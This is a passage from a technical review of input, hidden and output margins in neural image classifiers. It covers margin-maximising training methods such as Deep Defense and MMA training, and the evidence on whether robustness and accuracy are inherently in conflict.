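The path norm is the sum, over every path through the network, of the product of the squared weights on that path. In one case, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000 on small training sets.

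The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to measures of weight size, including the product in the bounds for deep networks, than to the plain margin. But with one learning rate, the inverse of the margin also stopped falling for a while as the training set grew, although accuracy kept improving smoothly. Zhang and Louis also point out that stability is not enough to make a measure useful. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, but it is widely regarded as a poor guide to how well modern networks generalise.

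Their list does not include hidden or constrained margins. Constrained margins should at least be immune to one of the problems they describe. For networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, Zhang and Louis proved that a suitable exponentially growing learning rate inflates the weights without changing the network's predictions at any step. In their experiments, measures based on weight size rose by many orders of magnitude while test error stayed flat. A distance in input space depends only on the predictions, so inflating the weights in this way cannot change it. It could still vary between optimisers that reach different decision boundaries with the same accuracy.

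### Newer and larger models

The networks in these comparisons are small by current standards. Mouton used only small images and networks with 2 to 12 layers, partly because measuring margins in larger networks takes a lot of computation.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) covers a wider range of models, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It measures how far an input can move in a given direction before the prediction changes. The ordinary input margin, which is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, is the smallest of these distances over all directions. In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, the average distance rose with test accuracy over ten epochs, with a correlation of 0.99.

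Between epochs 1 and 50, the average distance over the directions measured rose from about 7 to 11.5, but the distance shrank in the directions to which the network was most sensitive. This could help explain how the average input margin can fall during training while accuracy improves, as Wu and Yu reported. The correlation does not show that networks with larger distances are more accurate than others, because any two quantities that rise steadily during one training run will be strongly correlated.

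*Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) also examined hidden margins outside standard image classification, in networks that detect photographs with part of another picture pasted in. Across 20 image domains, margins at the first and last hidden layers correlated with the generalisation gap, but margins at the layers in between did not.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) computed a bound on test error for ImageNet models with up to 600 million parameters and found parts of it "highly predictive" of the actual error. The bound depends on how the data are spread across regions of the input space and how the network behaves within each region. It does not use distance to the decision boundary, so the result leaves open whether constrained or hidden margins would predict accuracy in models of that size.

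## Training methods that enlarge margins on purpose

Comparing trained networks does not show whether changing a network's margins would change its accuracy. Researchers can test this more directly by adding a term to the training objective that enlarges margins, then measuring accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images and under attack. The added term can also change other properties of the network, so any change in accuracy may not be due to the margins alone.

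### Which examples supply the gradient

Guo and Zhang describe most of these methods with one formula. Each training example i has a penalty r(−mᵢ), where mᵢ is its margin and r is an increasing function, so a larger margin means a smaller penalty. The regulariser is either the largest or the average penalty in the batch (the examples that the network processes in one training step).

If training minimises only the largest penalty, only the example with the smallest margin supplies a gradient, so training can converge slowly. With the plain average, where r(−m) is just −m, every example supplies a gradient, but moving a point from a distance of 5 to 6 lowers the average penalty as much as moving another from 0.1 to 1.1. Examples that are already robust can then dominate training and reduce accuracy on clean images. Both problems are reduced by choosing a function r that is steepest at small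 margins, or by capping the distance beyond which a larger margin no longer lowers the penalty.

For a batch with margins of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5, each example's share of the total weight is:

| Penalty | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 2 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Average of exp(−margin) | 54.7% | 36.7% | 8.2% | 0.4% |
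| Average with a cap at 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Some methods apply the penalty to all training examples, while others apply it only to those the network labels correctly. Guo and Zhang note that the choice makes little difference when the network can fit nearly all of its training data.

### Making the distance trainable

All these penalties need an estimate of the input margin that training can improve by adjusting the weights. By Guo and Zhang's account, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) used a single linear step. For two classes and a score f, they maximised

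|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the length of one DeepFool step. For Euclidean attacks, the denominator is the ordinary length of the gradient. For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

Deep Defense, which Yan, Guo and Zhang published in 2018, uses the length of the whole DeepFool perturbation, ‖Δᵢ‖. Finding it takes one to three steps on small images and three to six on ImageNet. The regulariser is

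(1/n) Σ R(−c‖Δᵢ‖) over correctly labelled examples + (1/n) Σ R(d‖Δᵢ‖) over mislabelled ones,

where c and d are positive constants and R is an increasing function that can give small margins more weight. Minimising it pushes correctly labelled examples away from the boundary and pulls mislabelled ones towards the region of their true class.

Training can lengthen these perturbations by raising the network's scores or by making those scores change more slowly around the image. To encourage slower change, training has to differentiate the gradient ∇f with respect to the weights, which requires second derivatives. Yan and colleagues point out that treating ∇f as fixed would only enlarge a normalised output margin, which has less effect on the input margin.

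Deep Defense was meant to improve robustness, but in a later comparison by Wu and Yu it also raised a convolutional network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 76.61% to 79.10%. Robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.4 rose from 28.89% to 56.38%, though Wu and Yu's attack may have missed some adversarial examples. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't fit the idea that larger average margins improve only robustness. Part of that gain could come from extra training, however, because Wu and Yu say Deep Defense is too slow for anything but fine-tuning a trained network.

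Yan and colleagues then developed adversarial margin maximisation to improve accuracy on new data. They preferred the smallest margin to the average on theoretical grounds, so ideally they would have regularised only the example with the smallest margin in the training set. But most batches would not contain that example and would provide no gradient for the regulariser. They therefore used an aggregation function that combines several examples from each batch, as a compromise between the smallest margin and the average.

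The full method improved test accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a house-number dataset, while training accuracy stayed about the same. Of the methods in this section, it comes closest to intervening on the minimum margin, and the result is consistent with the first part of the claim. But the method also moves examples other than the closest one, so its advantage over ordinary training does not show that the smallest margin matters more than the average.

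### Wu and Yu's average-margin regulariser

Wu and Yu wanted to raise the average margin without the cost of running an attack at every step. They minimise

Σ lossᵢ − λ Σ min(max(gᵢ, 0), τ) + β Σ ‖WₗWₗᵀ − I‖².

Here gᵢ is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, computed from the last hidden layer with the final weight vectors scaled to length 1. The difference between two such vectors has length at most 2, so the hidden margin is at least gᵢ/2. The last sum adds a penalty when a layer's weight matrix Wₗ is not orthogonal. If WₗWₗᵀ equals the identity matrix I, the layer cannot stretch any perturbation. When this holds for every hidden layer, the hidden margin is a lower bound on the input margin. Without this penalty, training could raise gᵢ by scaling up the earlier layers.

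The margin term gives no extra reward for leads beyond the cap τ. It gives no reward for mislabelled examples, so only the ordinary loss affects them. Wu and Yu set λ to 0.1 and chose τ between 5 and 50, with larger values for deeper networks.

They also proved that, for two classes, the loss with the capped margin term is Fisher-consistent, meaning that the score that minimises the expected loss at each input favours the more likely class. With unlimited data and a flexible enough family of classifiers, training would therefore approach the lowest possible error rate.

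The proof compares a score that favours the less likely class with its negative. Neither the ordinary loss nor the margin term increases as the output margin grows. Reversing the score's sign therefore lowers the loss on the more likely class by as much as it raises the loss on the other, so the expected loss falls. A score of exactly zero is not optimal because a small step towards the more likely class also lowers the expected loss.

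The cap also matters here because, with the logistic loss and λ = 0.1, the expected loss would otherwise have no minimum at any input where one class has a probability above about 91%. Raising the score would always lower the loss further.

Fisher consistency does not guarantee that a particular network trained on limited data will keep its accuracy. The theorem also leaves out the orthogonality penalty, which restricts the classifiers that training can reach. The results for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer show how much this penalty matters:

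| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.3 | At 0.4 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.04% | 39.77% | 26.67% | 16.77% | 9.95% | 0.17 |
| Orthogonality penalty only | 50.09% | 46.23% | 41.65% | 37.09% | 32.62% | 0.45 |
| Both terms | 50.36% | 46.28% | 42.81% | 39.06% | 35.67% | 0.54 |

Training with both terms tripled the average margin and raised robust accuracy at radius 0.4 by 25.7 percentage points. The orthogonality penalty alone produced 22.7 of those points and three quarters of the increase in the average margin. The average-margin term added about 3 points at radius 0.4 and almost nothing at 0.1. On MNIST, the penalty alone produced 29.0 of the 33.4 points that a similar network gained at radius 2.0.

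Wu and Yu suggest that the orthogonality penalty may work by itself because the ordinary loss already favours large output margins. Once the layers cannot stretch perturbations much, larger output margins also mean larger input margins. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy, and adding the average-margin term did not reduce it further.

### A doubtful win over adversarial training

Wu and Yu report that LeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 93.12% robust accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 2.0 with their method, compared with 87.51% with adversarial training. This result needs checking, given the doubts about their attack. A version of LeNet with fewer filters reached only 8.79% with the same regulariser and the same cap. In a larger convolutional network, adding the average-margin term to the orthogonality penalty raised the average margin from 1.34 to 1.40 and robust accuracy at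 2.0 from 26.96% to 97.33%. By Markov's inequality, robust accuracy at that radius can be at most 70% when the average margin is 1.40.

The regulariser may have weakened the attack by making the gradient vanish. In LeNet, it rewards leads of up to 40, and at a lead of 40 the gradient of the usual loss is of the order of 10⁻¹⁷.

For comparison, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, attacked every MNIST image up to 1,200 times at each radius, using many random starting points and perturbations made for other networks. Their network trained at radius 2.0 kept 72.70% accuracy at that radius, and the best network they tested kept 77.65%. Their architecture differed from Wu and Yu's, so this is not a re-test of those networks. Still, 93.12% would be an exceptional result, and the evidence for it is weak.

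### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues argue that methods based on a local linear estimate, including those of Elsayed and of Yan and their colleagues, had not achieved strong robustness because the estimate is often inaccurate. Their own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, searches for the boundary with an attack. In principle, it minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − mᵢ) over correctly labelled examples + β Σ lossⱼ over mislabelled ones.

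Training pushes each correctly classified example away from the boundary until its margin reaches d_max. Despite its name, the method maximises the average of these capped margins rather than the smallest margin.

The difficulty is to find out how the weights affect the distance. Let L be the highest rival score minus the correct class's score, so that L is zero on the boundary. Ding and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is proportional to the gradient of L at the nearest boundary point. For Euclidean distance,

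∇θ m = −∇θ L / ‖∇ₓL‖,

with both gradients on the right taken at that point. A small change to the weights that lowers L there puts the point back on the correct side and moves the boundary outwards. To enlarge a margin, it is therefore enough to find the nearest boundary point and train on it with the correct label. For ReLU networks, which are not smooth, Ding and colleagues proved a weaker version.

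In practice, an attack finds a promising direction, and a search along it finds the boundary. The algorithm stores each example's distance as the starting radius for the next search. Ding and colleagues also give clean images a third of the weight in the loss. Without this, the loss became so flat around the images that the boundary was hard to find with the attack.

The analysis also explains a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which uses the same radius ε for every example. If an example's margin is larger than ε, training raises a lower bound on the margin. If the margin is smaller than ε, the attack reaches a point well beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow.

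Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. Margins were below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images after adversarial training at a radius of 2.5, and for 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.

MMA training was also less sensitive to its settings than adversarial training at a fixed radius. With attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel, raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.59% to 84.36% and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.42% to 47.18%. Adversarial training at a fixed radius of 24/255 failed, with clean accuracy of 10.90%, about chance level. Increasing the radius gradually over the first 50 epochs raised clean accuracy to 58.36%, as expected from the analysis, because the radius then starts out smaller than most margins.

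TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack, outperformed MMA training at the usual test radius of 8/255, with 84.92% clean accuracy and 52.92% robust accuracy. MMA training with d_max = 32/255 did better only at radii of 16/255 and above.

### Holding margins back

The caps used by Wu and Yu and by Ding and colleagues stop the objective from rewarding distance that may be unnecessary. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argued that adversarial training enlarges margins too much in some directions, which lowers accuracy. Their method adds deliberately mislabelled examples to keep the boundary from moving too far, and they reported better clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Moderate-margin adversarial training, also from 2022, has the same goal and uses more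 finely adjusted adversarial examples.

How far each margin should extend depends on the radius that matters in use. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained residual networks with 18 layers at five radii and tested each network at all five. The drop in robust accuracy from one test radius to the next gives the share of images whose margins lie between the two. For CIFAR-10, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel, the shares are:

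| Training radius | Mislabelled | Margin 0 to 1/255 | 1/255 to 2/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 | 4/255 to 8/255 | Above 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 4.9% | 37.2% | 48.9% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 6.9% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 30.5% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 8.9% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 17.9% | 32.7% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 11.5% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% | 28.9% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 15.9% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 22.6% | 43.1% |

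The attack was PGD with 20 steps, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true margins may be somewhat smaller. Even so, training at the smallest radius moved most of the margin distribution outwards and reduced clean accuracy by only 2 points. Larger training radii gave more images margins above 8/255 but also caused more to be misclassified.

Hou and Liu instead train one network on a mixture of attack radii, giving it the expected radius as an extra input that it uses to rescale its internal features. With the radius set to match each test, it reached 93.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.16% under attack at radius 8/255. These figures come from two different classifiers in effect, because changing the radius setting moves the decision boundary, and a defender usually doesn't know the attack radius in advance.

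The fairer comparison fixes the setting at 8/255. Clean accuracy was then 87.44%, compared with 84.07% for a network trained only at 8/255, and robust accuracy at that radius was 45.16%, compared with 43.10%. Because both improved, the standard method had not reached the best available trade-off between them.

The method did not work equally well everywhere. These are the results for a larger residual network at 8/255, again under PGD with 20 steps:

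| Data set | Clean accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Robust accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Robust accuracy, adjustable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 45.09% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.24% | 22.95% | 22.21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.82% | 39.61% | 21.82% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the adjustable network lost almost half of the robust accuracy. These figures are for comparable methods on moderately sized networks. Larger networks trained on more data do better.

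### Output margins and stable predictions

Some recent work enlarges output margins and controls the network's sensitivity separately. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds two terms to the usual loss:

0.1 · max(0, 1 − output margin)² + 0.5 · (change in the predicted probabilities when the image is slightly noisy and blurred).

The margin penalty grows with the square of the amount by which an example's output margin falls below 1, so examples with the smallest margins have the most influence and those with margins of 1 or more have none. The consistency term, like Wu and Yu's orthogonality penalty, is meant to make the outputs change more slowly around each image.

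With a 50-layer residual network, accuracy rose from 87.63% to 91.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.41% to 69.23% on CIFAR-100. Khazem also tested the terms separately with ConvNeXt-Tiny on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 75.53% with neither term, 75.89% with the margin penalty alone, 76.21% with the consistency term alone and 77.65% with both. The margin penalty alone did little, much like the average-margin term in Wu and Yu's experiments.

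Khazem reports that the average output margin on CIFAR-100 test images rose from 2.31 to 3.64, while an estimate of sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52. The penalty stops at a margin of 1, so it is unlikely to have produced the whole rise directly. Khazem also reports identical before-and-after margins for both architectures, which suggests an error in at least one case.

In the robustness tests, the 50-layer network's average accuracy under common corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in weather rose by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The tests did not include adversarial attacks, and the sensitivity estimate averages over random noise, whereas an attacker looks for the most sensitive direction. The results therefore support a link between output margins, stability and accuracy, but provide little evidence about input margins.

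### Which part of the distribution moves

Ding and colleagues measured the distribution of input margins most directly, by searching for the shortest successful perturbation for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They counted the margin as zero if the model misclassified the original image. The average margin estimates the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. The last column below comes from their separate attacks on the full test set, with results for MMA training averaged over two runs.

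| Training (Euclidean radius) | Clean accuracy | Average margin | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 65.6% |
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 66.7% |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 76.0% | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 62.7% |
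| Adversarial, 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 55.6% |
| MMA, d_max = 1 | 88.4% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 66.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 63.9% |

Adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 raised all three margin quartiles at least sixfold. This large increase in the average margin came with a large gain in robust accuracy, which supports the second part of the claim as a rough guide.

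Increasing the training radius further, from 0.5 to 2.5, raised the average margin by almost half, but the lower quartile fell to zero. Images already far from the boundary moved farther away, while many others ended up on the wrong side. Robust accuracy at 0.5 fell by 10 percentage points despite the larger average margin. The problem that classifier B illustrated with five points therefore also occurs in trained networks.

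MMA training preserved more of the lower part of the margin distribution. With d_max = 3, its average margin was nearly the same as that of adversarial training at 1.5, but its lower quartile was 0.21 instead of 0.04 and its clean accuracy was 5 points higher. Models with nearly the same average margin can therefore lose quite different amounts of accuracy.

Wu and Yu's regulariser mainly enlarged the margins of images that the network already labelled correctly. In their CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the share of images with margins between 0 and 0.1 fell from 14.3% to 4.1%, and the share above 0.4 rose from 10.0% to 35.7%. The share of mislabelled images grew by 3.7 percentage points.

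On MNIST, MMA training with d_max = 2 increased margins across the whole distribution. The lower quartile rose from 1.19 to 1.81, the average from 1.57 to 2.15 and the upper quartile from 1.95 to 2.58. Accuracy on the full test set was 99.2% after ordinary training and 99.3% after MMA training.

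## How large a margin the data allow

On MNIST, MMA training enlarged margins without reducing accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 every robust method in the comparison reduced it. The cause could be the training methods, or it could be the data, if images of different classes lie so close together that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The fourth part of the claim, that the conflict is inherent, depends on which explanation is right.

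### A ceiling on the minimum margin

If a classifier correctly labels two training examples that have different labels and are a distance D apart, its prediction changes somewhere on the straight line between them. The two margins therefore add up to at most D, and the smaller one is at most D/2. The minimum margin of an error-free classifier therefore cannot exceed half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled examples. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two such examples are very close, the scores of an error-free classifier must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

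The nearest-neighbour rule reaches this ceiling on the training set. Let Dᵢ be the distance from training example i to the nearest example with another label. After a perturbation shorter than Dᵢ/2, the input is still closer to example i than to any example with another label, so the prediction stays the same. The margin at example i is therefore at least Dᵢ/2, and the smallest margin equals the ceiling.

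The average margin is bounded in a similar way. Moving example i to its nearest differently labelled neighbour changes the prediction of any error-free classifier, so no such classifier can have a margin above Dᵢ at example i. Among error-free classifiers, the nearest-neighbour rule therefore has the largest possible minimum margin and at least half the largest possible average margin. On the training set alone, and with no limit on the kind of classifier, the minimum and average margins need not conflict much.

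### Distances between classes in real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained ordinary networks and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The last column gives the share of training images on which the network withstood attacks at the usual radius.

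| Data set | Usual attack radius | Closest differently labelled pair | Ceiling on the minimum margin | Average distance to nearest other class | Ordinary network, robust training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.479 | 0% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.264 | 4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 | 0.492 | 7% |

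Yang and colleagues first removed a few bad examples from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN image, for instance, appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. With the bad examples removed, the ceiling is 1.5 to 18 times the usual attack radius, depending on the data set. Test images were also at least the distance in the third column from the nearest training image with a different label.

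Yang and colleagues then proved that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart across the whole data distribution, the rule that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. They concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

### How far ordinary networks fall short

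In input space, the networks in the table do not maximise the minimum margin, although Wu and Yu's abstract describes deep models as doing so. The attacks show that the minimum margin of the CIFAR-10 network is below 0.031, less than a third of the ceiling, and that on Restricted ImageNet it is below 6% of the ceiling. The minimum margin may still rise during training, as Wu and Yu reported, without coming close to the ceiling.

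The average margin falls short by even more. Almost every CIFAR-10 training image has a margin below 0.031, while the nearest-neighbour rule would give an average of at least 0.24. Both the minimum and the average are low, so this network did not give up average margin to reach the best possible minimum.

The architecture allows larger margins. When Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the test images as well, it withstood attacks of size 0.031 on 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images. The difficulty is achieving this on images the network has not seen. With adversarial training on the ordinary training set, the network withstood attacks on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images.

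Better generalisation can reduce the accuracy lost to robust training. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to TRADES on SVHN. At one setting, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

The strongest case for an inherent conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training examples. Each example has a label y and d + 1 features:

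y = +1 or −1, with equal probability

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

The first feature is a strong but imperfect clue. Each of the others is almost useless alone, but their average is very informative because the noise cancels out. Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, and let the attacker change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. Two simple classifiers then compare as follows, with margins measured by the largest change to any feature:

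| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average margin | Minimum margin, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | −1 |
| Average of the other features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 | about −0.01 |

The more accurate classifier has the higher minimum margin and the much lower average margin, exactly as Wu and Yu's account would predict.

Other classifiers face the same conflict. Suppose a classifier's error rate is δ. In 95% of examples, the first feature agrees with the label. If the attacker shifts all the other features of such an example by 2η against the label, the result looks exactly like an unattacked example of the opposite class with a misleading first feature. Examples with a misleading first feature make up 5% of the data, so the classifier can mislabel at most a share δ/0.05 = 20δ of them. But it labels an attacked example correctly only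 if it would mislabel the unattacked example that looks the same. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20δ = 19δ, and the remaining 5% of examples cannot raise this limit. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Real images also contain fragile but useful features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, removed the first 512 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy. The low-variance coordinate in the earlier two-coordinate example was unrelated to the class, but some low-variance directions in CIFAR-10 evidently help accuracy, and small perturbations can overwrite them.

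The first 16 components, by contrast, carry about 72% of the variance but gave only 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert combined them with the components after the 512th, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

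robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels without an attack, which are those with margin m ≤ 0. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, which are those with 0 < m ≤ ε.

Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 6.2% and a boundary error of 93.8%. Adversarial training reduced the boundary error to 40.0%, leaving fewer images in the vulnerable zone near the boundary, but it raised the natural error to 16.5% by putting more images on the wrong side.

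The formula is an identity and does not imply that lowering one error must raise the other, but Zhang and colleagues gave an example where it does. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. Neighbouring classes touch, so the data allow no margin above zero that holds everywhere.

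### Perturbations that leave the realistic inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) reply in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that accuracy and robustness concern different regions of input space. They model realistic images as lying on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, that occupies a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Test accuracy depends only on predictions on the manifold, but an ordinary adversarial attack can move an image off it.

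To measure this, they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. Because they knew the generating process, they could find the closest realistic image to any adversarial example. That image was almost always the original, so the perturbations led almost straight off the manifold. They also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the inputs to the generating process instead of the pixels. For handwritten characters and clothing, they used learned generators, and the resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8.

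Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, attacks on the manifold succeeded less often, which makes sense because these attacks search for ordinary mistakes on realistic images. The success rate of unrestricted attacks barely changed under ordinary training. On face photographs, the average size of the perturbation needed, an estimate of the average margin, also barely changed, so accuracy improved without a loss of average margin.

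However, these experiments changed only the amount of data. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found smaller adversarial distances in the more accurate ones. Its fitted curve for the largest pixel change falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. Both findings can be true, because architectures and training methods can differ in how they use fragile features even if more data alone does not reduce robustness.

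Stutz and colleagues also object that, in Tsipras and colleagues' model, the attacker can change the true label. With the numbers above, the odds are about three million to one that a typical attacked example whose first feature matched its original label now belongs to the opposite class, so the evidence supports changing the prediction. The objection is weaker for photographs, because people decide their labels and usually see no difference after an attack.

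The distances between images in a data set can overstate how much some photographs can change before people would disagree with their labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study in which about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their labels. The attack changed pixels by at most 0.031, although the closest differently labelled training images are 0.212 apart.

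### Separation does not make a robust classifier learnable

Yang and colleagues object that the normal distributions in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, whereas image classes appear to be separated. But samples from overlapping distributions can look separated too. A short calculation puts the closest differently labelled pair among 50,000 examples from this model about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the size of the attack. Yet no classifier is both very accurate and robust on data from this model.

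Yang and colleagues' own control experiment supports the same conclusion. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The closest differently labelled images were 0.125 apart within the training set and 0.098 apart between the test and training sets. Both distances are still more than twice the usual attack radius. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. A nearest-neighbour rule would be robust on these training images as well, although nobody can predict random labels for new images.

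Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers every input the data source can produce, but that they measured only samples. They argue that inputs from different classes must rarely be closer together than the measured pairs, since no closer pairs appear in the test sets. Even if they are right, building the theorem's classifier requires knowing every input in each class, and a nearest-neighbour rule based on a finite training set only approximates it.

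Even when the data distribution separates the classes completely, there is no guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned. Prach and Lampert proved this with inputs whose first d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random. The label is an arbitrary function of those coordinates, and the last coordinate equals a tiny number δ times the label. Reading the sign of the last coordinate gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker can erase it with a perturbation of size δ. A robust classifier exists, because rounding the other coordinates back to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, but learning it requires the label of every combination of those coordinates.

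For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 23 coordinates, giving about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%. Any learning method therefore achieves less than 51% robust accuracy, averaged over all possible labelling functions. No algorithm could do better without more data, unlike in the case Vardi and colleagues described, where a robust network exists but gradient descent doesn't find it.

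Prach and Lampert also proved that enough data would solve the problem. If every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at radius δ, the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For δ = 0.1 and ten dimensions, that is 370 billion examples. Images have far more dimensions, though their structure may make them much easier to learn than the worst case.

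### More data and larger models

On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Longer training helped much less. Their networks could reach almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Limited data therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than limited model size, at least on this data set.

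*LipNeXt* (2026) supports this with certified models that have up to billions of parameters. As the models grew, clean accuracy kept rising but certified robust accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to overfitting on small data sets.

Generated images can supply more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million of them and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 from 71% to 74%. Their fitted trends level off near 90%, about the same as people's accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took somewhat over 10²¹.

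More data does not necessarily reduce the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training, because ordinary training benefits from more data too. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training sets were small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full data sets. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments with generated letters, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

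In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated how much clean accuracy 186 robust models published up to 2024 lost compared with ordinary training. The table shows the average loss in percentage points. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the reference, so the last column includes only models with an exact match.

| Benchmark | Average robust accuracy | Average accuracy cost | Cost, exact matches only |
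|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change 8/255 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, largest pixel change 8/255 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, largest pixel change 4/255 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

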